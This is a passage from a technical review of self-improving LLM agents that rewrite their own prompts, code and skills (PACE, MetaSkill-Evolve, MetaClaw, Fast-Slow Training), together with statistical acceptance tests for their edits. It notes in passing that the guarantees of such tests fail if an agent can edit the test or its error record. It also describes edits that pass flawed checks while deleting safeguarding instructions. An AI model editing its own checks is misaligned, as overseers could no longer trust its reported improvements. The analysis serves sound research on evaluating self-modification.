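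These guarantees can take a very long time to apply. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shortens this initial period, called the burn-in, from about S⁶A³H²⁸ steps for an earlier algorithm to about SAH¹⁰, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the episode length. If S, A and H are all 10, even the shorter burn-in is about a trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), in theory, about log T policy changes are enough under certain conditions, but current algorithms still change their policy almost as often as they collect data.

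### Teleodynamic Learning

ter Horst and Zambrano (2026), in *Teleodynamic Learning*, make a claim about the frequency of structural changes alone. Their system, DE11, classifies examples with logical rules. The fast loop adjusts the rules' numerical parameters, and the slow loop adds rules or splits existing ones. Structural moves use up an internal quantity called energy, which correct predictions replenish. The system makes a move only if it improves a score that combines prediction error, complexity and energy cost.

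Ter Horst and Zambrano state as a proposition, but do not prove, that the share of steps with a structural move tends to zero with probability 1. They argue that energy requirements, waiting periods and the penalty on complexity should make such moves rare. In their main configuration, however, the program allows at most 20 optional structural moves and none after step 500. The share of these moves after T steps is therefore at most 20/T, which tends to zero whatever the system has learned.

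ter Horst and Zambrano also report that the system usually stops changing its structure before these limits take effect. Their details cast doubt on this. The published algorithm declares the structure frozen only when it reaches one of the two limits. On Iris, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species, runs end with 22 to 24 rules. The limit of 20 moves would produce about that number, since the system must create one rule for each species and each optional move adds one more. They leave open whether structural change can be proved to stop without the limits.

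Even a proof of the proposition would not show that the changes help, because a program that made 20 random edits and then stopped would also satisfy it. A slow loop that stops after a fixed number of moves can also get stuck far from a good structure, just as a Robbins-Monro process can if its step sizes have a finite sum. Bai and colleagues avoid this weakness by bounding the regret as well as the number of changes.

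On Iris, DE11 averaged 93.3% accuracy over ten runs with the limits on structural moves. Without the freeze, it grew more than 40 rules and scored 86.7%, but the test set has only 45 flowers, so the difference is three flowers. Accuracy was lowest, at 66.7%, with no optional structural moves.

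## When an agent should change its own structure

An agent that can rewrite its own code needs a trigger for trying a structural change and an acceptance test for keeping it. Two systems from 2026 use different triggers. *PACE*, published in May, edits its code once prompt edits have stopped helping. *MetaSkill-Evolve*, published in July, revises its improvement procedure at fixed intervals. Both keep a change to the prompt, code or task skill if it raises the score on a limited set of questions, so their results also depend on how often a useless change passes by chance.

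### Waiting until prompt edits stop helping

*PACE* runs for at most 20 steps and begins each one by searching for a better prompt while the code stays fixed. The model that answers the questions also writes some of the candidate prompts, either by diagnosing its own failures and proposing fixes or by merging two prompts with complementary strengths. Other candidates come from a library of handwritten variations. *PACE* tries the candidates on small batches of training questions, keeps those with the best accuracy for the number of tokens they use, and picks the one that scores highest on validation questions.

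It then calculates what the latest round of prompt search gained:

gain = U(Pₜ, C) − U(Pₜ₋₁, C)

Here U is accuracy on validation questions and Pₜ is the prompt after round t. *PACE* keeps searching for prompts while the gain exceeds a threshold ε, set to 0.01. When the gain falls to ε or below, *PACE* allows an edit to the control logic. The model receives a summary of recent failures, sorted into runtime errors, format violations and faulty reasoning, and rewrites the code that solves each problem. Fixed checks block code that doesn't compile or that alters the functions for calling the model.

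The new code C′ replaces the old only if it stays within the resource budget and

U(P, C′) > U(P, C) + δ

where the margin δ is 0.02. After an accepted edit, *PACE* returns to prompt search so that the prompt can adapt to the new code.

The trigger compares two noisy scores, so with few questions it can be only slightly better than chance at recognising saturation. Suppose the old and new prompts answer the same 50 questions, and 10% of the outcomes differ. The standard error of the gain is then about 4.5 percentage points. If the new prompt is really two points better, it has a 41% chance of showing a gain of one point or less, which would open the code to editing too early. If it is no better, it has the same chance of showing a gain of more than one point, which would keep the code closed for another round.

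### What *PACE* achieved

Ling and colleagues tested *PACE* on three frozen models with 4, 9 and 14 billion parameters. They used MMLU and IFEval along with MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems in 11 languages, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs, in per cent:

| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Prompt edits only | Code edits only | *PACE* |
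|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| | MGSM | 79.5 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| | HotpotQA | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| | IFEval | 69.1 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLU | 81.8 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |
| | MGSM | 85.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| | HotpotQA | 75.4 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 80.3 |
| | IFEval | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | MMLU | 80.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
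| | MGSM | 77.0 | 81.4 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| | HotpotQA | 59.6 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| | IFEval | 78.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.7 |

*PACE* has the highest score in all 12 rows, and it also beat four published optimisers. Its lead over the better of the two single methods ranges from 0.1 to 6.5 points, with a median of 1.6. The combined method also varies less between runs, with an average standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for code edits alone. These figures don't account for error from the choice of test questions, because every run used the same ones. IFEval had only 141 questions, so each is worth 0.7 points.

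The methods in the table use different amounts of computation per question. The code that the 9B model wrote for MMLU samples three answers, returns any answer that at least two share, and otherwise asks the model to check the leading one. Its code for IFEval generates three responses, has the model score each against the instructions, and repairs the best if it still breaks a rule. Ling and colleagues estimate that the model's programs use 5.1 times as many tokens per question as the unmodified agent on IFEval, 3.6 times as many on MMLU, 5.2 on MGSM and 1.6 on HotpotQA. None of the baselines takes a vote among three answers to the original prompt, which would show how much of the gain comes from the extra calls alone.

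The token counts do support trying prompt edits first. On MMLU, prompt edits raised the 9B model's accuracy by 1.4 points and used about 100 extra tokens per question. Code edits then added 5.7 points and used about 1,140 more tokens per question, so prompt edits gained nearly three times as much accuracy per extra token.

Ling and colleagues also counted the code edits that the two smaller models proposed in three runs on each benchmark. Across these 24 runs, 271 of the 306 proposed edits ran without errors and 187 passed the acceptance test, which is nearly eight accepted edits per run of at most 20 steps. Structural change in *PACE* is therefore rare only compared with the many prompts it tries within each step. Of the 84 working edits that *PACE* rejected, 80 had shown no gain, so the margin δ can have caused at most four of these rejections.

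Prompt edits are easy to make, but they can still make an agent worse. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers, calls software tools and has to follow company policy. The strictest score is the share of tasks that the agent completes in all four trials. On 50 airline tasks, prompt edits alone cut this score for Qwen3-4B from 0.120 to 0.040, or from six tasks to two. *PACE* scored 0.060, although its average success rate in a single trial was slightly higher than the unmodified agent's (0.275 against 0.265). *PACE* did best on every measure for the 9B model and on the retail tasks for the 4B model.

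In a retail run with the 9B model, one code edit raised the number of completed tasks from 93 to 96 out of 115. The new code checked tool calls before making them, and the number of tasks with tool errors fell from 11 to 4. *PACE* then returned to prompt search but discarded the next three rounds because they all lowered the score. Ling and colleagues validated these edits on the same tasks they used for the final test, so the τ-bench gains may partly reflect fitting to those tasks.

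### How much the waiting matters

Ling and colleagues varied both thresholds for the 9B model. Setting ε to 0 turned code editing off, although the rule as written would still allow an edit after a round with no gain. Setting ε to 1 allowed code edits after the first round of prompt search.

| ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.2 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
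| IFEval | 71.8 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 72.5 |

For δ, a value of −1 accepts every working edit:

| δ | −1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.3 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| IFEval | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

Waiting had a half-point advantage on MMLU, which is four of the 800 test questions and less than the standard deviation between runs. The acceptance test added 0.6 points. The MMLU results are therefore almost no evidence for either rule.

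Waiting has a clearer advantage on IFEval, at 3.6 points, or about five questions. But this is one model on one benchmark. In the sweeps, the default values of ε and δ also have the highest test accuracy or tie for it. If Ling and colleagues chose the defaults from these results, part of the advantage comes from that choice.

The sweep over δ may also be weak evidence about the margin's effect. The main text describes validation on fresh subsets of varying size, but the appendix says the test for new solver code uses 12 fixed questions. Accuracy on 12 questions changes in steps of 8.3 points, so if the appendix is right, margins of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 all require at least one more correct answer than before. The 1.5-point spread in IFEval scores across these three settings would then be entirely noise.

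### Changing the improvement procedure at fixed intervals

In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, the five files of the meta-skill control how the system revises the task skill. Each iteration starts from the worst failure in a batch of training examples. The system tries one to three revisions, which may draw on attempts from other branches of the search. It scores each revision on validation examples, and only those that score higher than their parent can become starting points for later revisions.

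Every H iterations, the slow loop gathers the diagnoses and score changes from recent revisions into one report, formatted like a single failed example. The system processes this report as it would a failed example, but rewrites the meta-skill files instead of the task skill.

The system uses a new meta-skill without testing it first. It relies on later selection among branches, each with its own task skill and meta-skill. It chooses the next branch using a score that adds the branch's current validation score, half the average gain from its revisions, and a small bonus if it has rarely been chosen. A bad meta-skill can therefore waste several iterations before its branch's score falls below the others. The default run has five iterations and updates the meta-skill every two (H = 2), so the first update can influence three later iterations and the second only one.

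Wang and colleagues tested the system with Gemma-4 31B, a frozen model from Google, on questions about office documents (OfficeQA), questions that require web search (SealQA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). Accuracy on held-out test examples was as follows, in per cent:

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
| Fixed, handwritten skill | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
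| Fast loop only | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
| Both loops | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |

They attribute the gains between the last two rows, 6.4 points on OfficeQA and 8.1 on SealQA, to the slow loop. But they also describe the fast-loop version as trying only one revision per iteration, instead of up to three, and being unable to consult other branches. Some of the gain may come from the other version's wider search.

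In a second experiment, they varied H while holding the number of meta-skill updates at three, so a larger H also meant a longer run:

| H | Fast iterations | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 48.94 | 44.14 | 90.38 |
| 4 | 12 | 41.35 | 44.14 | 90.38 |
| 8 | 24 | 39.84 | 43.24 | 88.46 |

The H = 2 run had one more iteration and one more meta-skill update than the headline run. On OfficeQA it scored 48.94 instead of 55.32, the same as the version with only the fast loop. Wang and colleagues warn that the two runs need not match. Still, either the extra iteration and update removed the gain, or nearly identical set-ups can differ by 6.4 points through chance, in which case a single comparison can't establish a slow-loop effect of that size. The SealQA result held up better, since 44.14 is still 6.9 points above the fast-loop version. On ALFWorld, the H = 2 run scored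 below the fast-loop version.

Chance is the more likely explanation because the test sets are small. If each score is the percentage of correct answers, 48.94% and 55.32% correspond to 23 and 26 out of 47, or to 46 and 52 out of 94. No number of correct answers out of 47 or 94 gives the 31.78% in the top row of the first table or the 41.35% for H = 4, so the scores may not all come from the same questions. On ALFWorld, the slow loop's whole advantage is consistent with solving one more task out of 52, or two more out of 104. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues treat differences of one to four examples as noise on tests of about 87 to 107 examples.

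Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy at larger H, which reached nine points on OfficeQA, to the meta-skill going out of date. But those runs were also longer, giving the fast loop two and four times as many iterations. A longer search has more chances to pick revisions that scored well on the validation examples only by chance, which would produce the same decline. Separating the two explanations would require runs of equal length with different values of H.

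Neither paper compares its trigger with the other's. A fixed interval needs no estimate of saturation and leaves time to gather evidence between changes. It suits a system whose losses build up at a steady, known rate, as the interval formula assumes. In other systems, it makes unnecessary changes and delays needed ones. A saturation trigger responds to need, but it can't distinguish a prompt that has reached its limit from a search that is failing to find better prompts.

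Other systems change their structure when they fail, as Ashby's homeostat did. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that solves each task both with and without its memory. If memory didn't help, the agent writes a new guideline about how to use past experience. Among systems that also train weights, Fast-Slow Training has an adaptive trigger, and the agent MetaClaw waits until its user is idle.

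### How often a worthless edit passes

Suppose an agent compares its old and new code on the same 100 validation questions, and 10% of them change outcome. If the edit is worthless, each changed outcome is equally likely to be a win (wrong before, right now) or a loss. A question then contributes +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.1. The standard error of the measured gain is

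√(0.1/100) ≈ 0.032

A margin of δ = 0.02 is only 0.63 standard errors above zero, so under the normal approximation the worthless edit passes about 26% of the time. If the agent tests ten such edits independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. An exact count gives slightly lower figures, 21% and 91%, because a gain above 0.02 on 100 questions requires at least three more wins than losses.

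To reduce the rate for a single edit to 5%, the margin has to equal 1.645 standard errors:

n = 0.1 × (1.645/0.02)² ≈ 680 questions

Keeping the chance of at least one mistake across all ten edits at 5% takes about 1,650 questions per edit. Testing an edit that changes 30% of the outcomes takes about 2,000 questions even at the error rate for a single edit, because the results are noisier.

A larger test also makes good edits more likely to pass if their true gain exceeds the margin. An edit with a true gain of four points passes about 74% of the time with 100 questions and 95% with 680. An edit with a true gain of exactly two points, equal to the margin, passes about half the time regardless of the test's size.

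On the 12-question test described in the appendix to *PACE*, a worthless edit that changes 10% of outcomes would pass about 30% of the time. The HotpotQA results for Qwen3-4B are consistent with a test that lets worthless edits through. *PACE* accepted 22 code edits in three runs, and each should have gained at least 8.3 points on the 12 questions, but the model's mean accuracy over ten runs was only 0.1 points above that of the unmodified agent. The accepted edits cannot all have been worthless, because *PACE* accepted 69% of the working edits it tested and a worthless edit passes less than half the time.

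Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of inflation. Their agents repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best of four rewrites if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. Hu and Tang also measured held-out accuracy on 600 questions that the agents never saw. The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one setting, eight loops raised their selection scores by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

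The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the task and model. The acceptance test therefore matters more as the agent improves, because a growing share of the proposed rewrites is harmful.

### Tests with statistical guarantees

A fresh validation set for every decision removes the bias from reuse. Wei and colleagues give a rule for this case. If an agent makes at most N comparisons, each on m fresh questions, it should accept an edit only if the measured gain exceeds

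√(2 ln(N/α)/m)

With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted edit is then a real improvement. For ten edits, α = 5% and m = 100, the required gain is 33 points. The rule is strict because it allows for edits that change every outcome. An agent that knows only 10% of outcomes change can use the smaller numbers above, but even 1,650 new questions for each of ten edits is far more than the 200 training questions from which *PACE* draws its validation subsets.

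Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, spread one error budget over a whole run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The k-th test may wrongly accept an edit with probability at most

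αₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

The allowed chance of accepting an edit that brings no improvement is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These values add up to no more than 5% however long the run, so the chance of accepting even one such edit is at most 5%. This guarantee holds only if the agent can't edit the test or the record of how much of the 5% it has used.

In a small training run that followed this rule, an image classifier generated two possible changes to itself and tested each on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first change did better than the previous version on 3,941 draws and worse on 954, so the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points during development, but in the test it did better on 401 draws and worse on 405, so the system kept the previous version.

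Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which a program adjusted a numerical method. Accepting every change that looked better on eight trials caused at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. Their rule caused none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change matched both results with fewer evaluations, so the budget for the whole run had no measurable benefit in this simulation.

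The budget also makes later improvements harder to accept. In one calculation, a test with up to 512 observations detects a given real gain 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level allowed for the tenth attempt. An agent with this rule changes its structure less and less often, even when good changes are still available.

A test can use fewer evaluations by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Shawn (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents*, treats the comparison as a series of bets. The method is also called PACE. The agent starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each time the edit changes an outcome, the agent bets half its money that the change is a win, so a win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the edit once it has at least 20 units. If the edit is worthless, the bets are fair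 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The quickest possible acceptance takes eight wins in a row.

Shawn compared this betting rule with a simple rule that kept any edit that scored higher on 40 reused questions. When no large improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on a separate check. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under the simple rule. The betting rule accepted almost no edits and left accuracy unchanged. Its guarantee covers each edit separately, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of edits.

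If fresh questions are unavailable, the agent can limit what it learns from the old ones. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tell the part of the system that proposes edits only whether each edit passed. Later proposals can then depend on the evaluation set only through the sequence of accepted and rejected edits, and the test accounts for every sequence that could have occurred. After two acceptances in nine rounds with one candidate each, 36 sequences are possible, and the tenth candidate would need about 20 wins without a loss to pass.

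Such a strict test needs a large evaluation set. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 or 10,000 examples in a task where an agent adjusted a machine-learning program. Their method made no false acceptances, while other methods had false acceptance rates of up to 20.7%. Its final score was within 0.04 points of the best of the other methods, so false acceptances apparently did little to reduce their final performance.

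### Whether stricter tests produce better agents

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test because an edit can raise the average score while breaking items the agent already solved. It compares the old and new versions item by item, can count a loss more heavily than a win, and accepts an edit only if its wins reliably outweigh its losses. Eight wins and no losses would pass, but five wins and three losses would not. The paper reports that, across five benchmarks and four models, this test lowered the share of solved items that accepted edits broke in 19 of 20 settings. It also had the best final score in all 20, beating the usual rule by an average of 8.7 points.

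Hu and Tang found less support for stricter rules. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times, and none of the stricter rules reliably beat the simple one over whole runs. On a question-sorting task, one standard test lost 7.4 points of the available gain for one model and 12.3 for another because it rejected too many good edits. Drawing a new selection set each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

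One possible reason is that reusing questions makes the simple rule stricter. If the current version was accepted partly through luck, its score on those questions is inflated, and a new candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can block bad edits, but it can also keep a better version from replacing a lucky one.

The two studies tested different things. Wang, Xia and colleagues edited longer skill documents. Under the usual rule, accepted edits caused failures on up to 45.6% of the items already solved, so a strict test had more failures to prevent. They also tuned the strict test's settings on held-out data and report a single score for each setting. Hu and Tang's design is more reliable, but their agents edited only instructions, not code.

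Hu and Tang also derive how large the margin should be for a single decision on fresh data. If the true effects of proposed edits have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the test has standard error e, the best margin for one candidate is

−μe²/s²

Suppose the average edit lowers the score by three points and s is also three points. With 100 questions and 10% of outcomes changing, e is about 3.2 points and the margin should be about 3.3. With 12 questions, e is about 9.1 and the margin should be about 28 points, or four more correct answers. If the average edit is neutral, the margin should be zero. A fixed margin such as 0.02 can't suit all these cases, and calculating a better one requires a pilot study of how good the agent's proposals are.

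This calculation weights gained and lost points equally. When a change is hard to undo, avoiding a bad edit matters more than making a good one, which favours the guarantees of Wu and colleagues. When the agent can restore a prompt or code file in seconds, missing good edits may do more harm than accepting bad ones.

A separate set of questions can measure how much the agent has improved, whichever test is used to select edits. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of the agent on 64 questions that were not used for selection. In loops with 16 selection questions, this added about a tenth to the amount of evaluation, removed the average bias in the reported gain, and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

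### Rollback

As a second safeguard, *PACE* runs a fuller evaluation after it accepts new code and can restore the old version if the score has fallen. Only edits that pass the small test need this evaluation, which reduces the amount of testing.

The second test is noisy too. With 100 questions and 10% of outcomes changing, a worthless edit passes about half the time, and an edit that really adds two points shows a loss and is rolled back about 26% of the time.

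Rollback also depends on the fault showing up in a score. When several of an agent's instructions guard against the same error, deleting one changes no measured result, as *TAME* (2026) describes. The deletion therefore passes acceptance tests, and the lost protection shows only when the agent runs on a different model. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates that when outcomes vary randomly between attempts and ties are rare, the simple rule accepts just under half of edits that have no effect. Requiring that neither half of the test set gets worse and at least one gets better reduces this to at most a third. A test that counts only changed outcomes on identical questions rejects the deletion of one of these instructions if no outcome changes, but it also rejects every other edit without a measurable benefit, including useful simplifications of the code.

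## Adapting an agent's text and its weights together

*PACE* and *MetaSkill-Evolve* keep the model frozen, so they can store what they learn only in text and code. In systems that also train the weights, the text usually changes faster than the weights, and a change to either affects how the other adapts.

### Why text is fast and weights are slow

An edit to an agent's text takes effect immediately, whereas training needs many scored attempts to change the weights reliably. Text edits can also use more detailed evidence than a reward of 1 or 0, which carries at most one bit of information about an attempt. For example, a written diagnosis can identify the step that failed.

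Tiwari and colleagues demonstrate this with a puzzle in which the model must find the route between two nodes from a shuffled list of links. Twenty-five chains leave the starting node, but only one reaches the goal, and an answer earns a reward only if every node in it is right. The untrained model failed all 16 attempts at each of 50 puzzles. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 weight updates because there were almost no successes to learn from. When a second model also read the failed attempts and revised the prompt, rewards appeared after about 50 updates, and reinforcement learning could then train the weights on the successes.

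Text takes up room in the context, which is the text a model can read at once, and adds computation to every call. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), an agent could carry up to 75,776 tokens of past experience, about three times its allowance for a new attempt. Trained behaviour takes up no context, but one set of weights serves every task, so an update that helps with one task can harm another.

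Updating both an agent's text and its weights creates two problems. A prompt can be a poor match for the current weights because the search that produced it used earlier ones, and training data can be stale because the agent generated it under text that it no longer uses. Fast-Slow Training alternates between revising prompts and revising weights, MetaClaw delays training until the user is away, and Experience Funnel trains the weights to reproduce behaviour that first depended on text.

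### Co-training: Fast-Slow Training

Each cycle of Fast-Slow Training uses the same batch of problems to search for prompts and then to make six weight updates. The prompt optimiser, GEPA, starts from the previous cycle's prompts and keeps a set of prompts that do well on different problems.

The model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts. Attempt i has the advantage

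Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.3 and each failure about −0.8. All the prompts share one average, so the comparison reflects differences between prompts as well as chance.

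Tiwari and colleagues compared Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning alone on CodeIO, mathematics problems, and HoVer-hard, in which the model writes a search query for the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Fast-Slow Training matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone with a third as many weight updates on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and about 70% as many on mathematics. Even counting the attempts used in prompt search, it needed 51% fewer attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16% fewer on mathematics.

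Fast-Slow Training also seems to have a higher ceiling than reinforcement learning alone. Curves fitted to the results level off at 47.4% for Fast-Slow Training and 43.0% for reinforcement learning on CodeIO, at 49.2% and 46.4% on mathematics, and at 25.0% and 17.3% on HoVer-hard. The fitted gap on HoVer-hard is probably too large, because the best model version from reinforcement learning alone scored 19.7%, above its own fitted ceiling. The best version from Fast-Slow Training scored 22.9%.

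Tiwari and colleagues measure drift by the KL divergence from the base model, the model before training. This is the average of

log(p_trained/p_base)

over the tokens that the trained model generates, where each p is the probability that a model gives to the token. It is zero if the two models behave identically. At equal accuracy, drift under Fast-Slow Training was up to 70% lower. There was no such difference on mathematics, where the starting model followed instructions poorly and so gained little from better prompts.

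The weights drift less under Fast-Slow Training partly because the prompt holds some of what the system learns. On CodeIO after 650 updates, these weights scored 43.1% with the prompt evolved alongside them and 25.1% without it. Weights trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without an evolved prompt. A developer who later removes the prompt from the co-trained system therefore loses most of the gain.

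Large drift can reduce plasticity, a model's ability to learn further tasks. Tiwari and colleagues took two models trained on mathematics, one with reinforcement learning alone and one co-trained, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach each of them HoVer-hard. The first model fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there for the rest of the 400-update test, while the co-trained model learned almost as well as the base model. In another test, a single run switched from HoVer to CodeIO to physics questions, with 200 updates on each. By the end of the run, reinforcement learning alone scored 20.4% on CodeIO and Fast-Slow Training scored 40.6%.

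Smaller drift does not seem to explain this second result. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift still reached only 20.2%, although Tiwari and colleagues report only one penalty strength. Mixing in old problems gave 19.1%, while optimising the prompt once at the start of each task gave 34.2%. About two thirds of the advantage on CodeIO therefore came from having a prompt suited to the task, and the rest from continuing to revise it. The methods also forgot about equally, all keeping between 44% and 46% on HoVer.

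### How often the prompts need revising

Tiwari and colleagues varied the cycle length T, the number of weight updates between prompt revisions, from 6 to 48. Accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard. Reinforcement learning alone scored 39.7% and 19.7%, so the longest cycle lost most of the method's advantage. The CodeIO score for reinforcement learning alone was measured after 500 updates instead of 700.

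The likely cause is a mismatch between the prompts and the weights. The best prompts depend on the current weights, and a longer cycle lets the weights move further from the ones GEPA searched with. The size of the effect is uncertain. On HoVer-hard, apparently identical settings (eight prompts and T = 6) gave 21.9% in one comparison and 22.9% in another. That one-point difference is smaller than the 2.5-point fall across the whole sweep, but about as large as the loss per doubling.

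Longer cycles use less computation because a smaller share of attempts goes to prompt search. The reported share is 41.6% at T = 6 and 6.0% at T = 48, but average counts elsewhere in the paper imply about 31% at T = 6. The longest cycle needs 38% fewer attempts per weight update than the shortest if the 41.6% figure is right, and 27% fewer if the 31% figure is.

An adaptive version started a prompt search only when a running average of the training reward had stopped improving. It scored 20.6% on HoVer-hard, barely above the result for T = 48, with a fraction of the searching that short cycles require. *PACE* does the reverse, changing the slow variable when the fast one stalls. Here the prompts, the fast variable, changed only after progress from training the weights had stalled, and by then they had probably been mismatched to the weights for some time.

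The sweep changes the amount of prompt search along with its timing, because a cycle eight times as long has an eighth as many searches. Tiwari and colleagues ran controls that help to separate the two. One of them optimised the prompt on the base model, froze it, and then trained the weights. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
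| Base model with an optimised prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Prompt search first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The optimised prompt helped the base model a great deal, but the benefit had disappeared by the end of training, presumably because the weights learned the same things from the reward. A larger initial search did not change this. On HoVer-hard, accuracy after training was 18.7% with the ordinary search budget and 18.5% with a budget as large as Fast-Slow Training uses over 300 updates. Tiwari and colleagues did not try giving the 48-update cycle eight times as much search per cycle, which would be a closer test of the sweep.

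Another control optimised the prompt after training. A separate evaluation on 221 HoVer-hard problems compared it with several pairings of weights and prompt:

| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Original | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Optimised after training | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training | Original | 11.6 |
| Fast-Slow Training | Optimised for the base model | 17.9 |
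| Fast-Slow Training | Evolved during training | 21.2 |

The prompt made for the base model is better than the original one, even with weights it wasn't made for. It scores 3.3 points below the evolved prompt, which suggests a mismatch with the weights, but that gap is about seven problems out of 221. The gap between co-training and late prompt search is about four problems. The ordering fits the sweep, but these differences are too small to settle how much co-training adds to a good prompt search at the end.

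### Deferred training: MetaClaw

Fast-Slow Training uses a prepared set of problems. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an assistant that already serves a user, so training has to fit around the user's schedule.

MetaClaw's text is a library of skills, which are short instructions such as "make a backup before changing a file". For each task, the agent retrieves the skills closest in meaning to the request. Once enough failures accumulate, a language model reads them and writes new skills, which apply from the next task on. The update rule never removes skills, so the library only grows.

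The slow loop trains an adapter on a remote server. Loading the new version briefly interrupts the assistant, so training runs only when the user seems to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. It also waits until it has enough trajectories, the recorded sequences of actions from past tasks. The timing does not depend on whether new skills have stopped helping.

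Because the weights are trained after the skills are updated, the training data may be stale. Suppose the agent edits a file correctly but makes no backup, and scores zero. MetaClaw adds a skill about backups that afternoon and trains the weights overnight. If the training data include the old trajectory, its low score makes every action in it less likely, including the correct edit, even though the new skill already prevents the mistake. Training could pair the trajectory with the skills the agent had at the time, but the weights would then learn to act under a prompt the agent no longer uses.

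MetaClaw therefore stamps every trajectory with the version number of the skill library. When the library changes, the trainer discards all trajectories from older versions. If training needs 64 trajectories and the library changes after every 40 tasks, the weights never train, so the fast loop has to leave the library unchanged long enough for the slow loop to collect the trajectories it needs.

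The rule is also not entirely clear, because Xia and colleagues describe training data that span several versions of the library, but their algorithm discards data from all older versions whenever the library changes. The algorithm also sends failed trajectories only to the skill writer, so the weights learn little directly from failures, even those that happen under the current skills.

Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on simulated office work, with 346 questions over 30 workdays in Part I and 588 over 14 workdays in Part II. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a file that has to pass automatic checks. The table gives the mean score per question and the share of files that passed every check, in per cent:

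| Model | Version | Part I score | Part I files | Part II score | Part II files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Unmodified | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Skills | 44.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Unmodified | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Skills | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Skills and training | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |

For Kimi-K2.5, skills raised the mean score by about six points in each part, and training added about 12 more. In Part I, skills alone did not increase the share of files the model completed, but training raised it from 2.0% to 16.5%.

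Xia and colleagues did not test a version that trained the weights without the skills, so these results can't show whether the skills made training more effective. They also did not test the version stamps separately. A direct test of the stamps would compare the full system with one that keeps its old trajectories.

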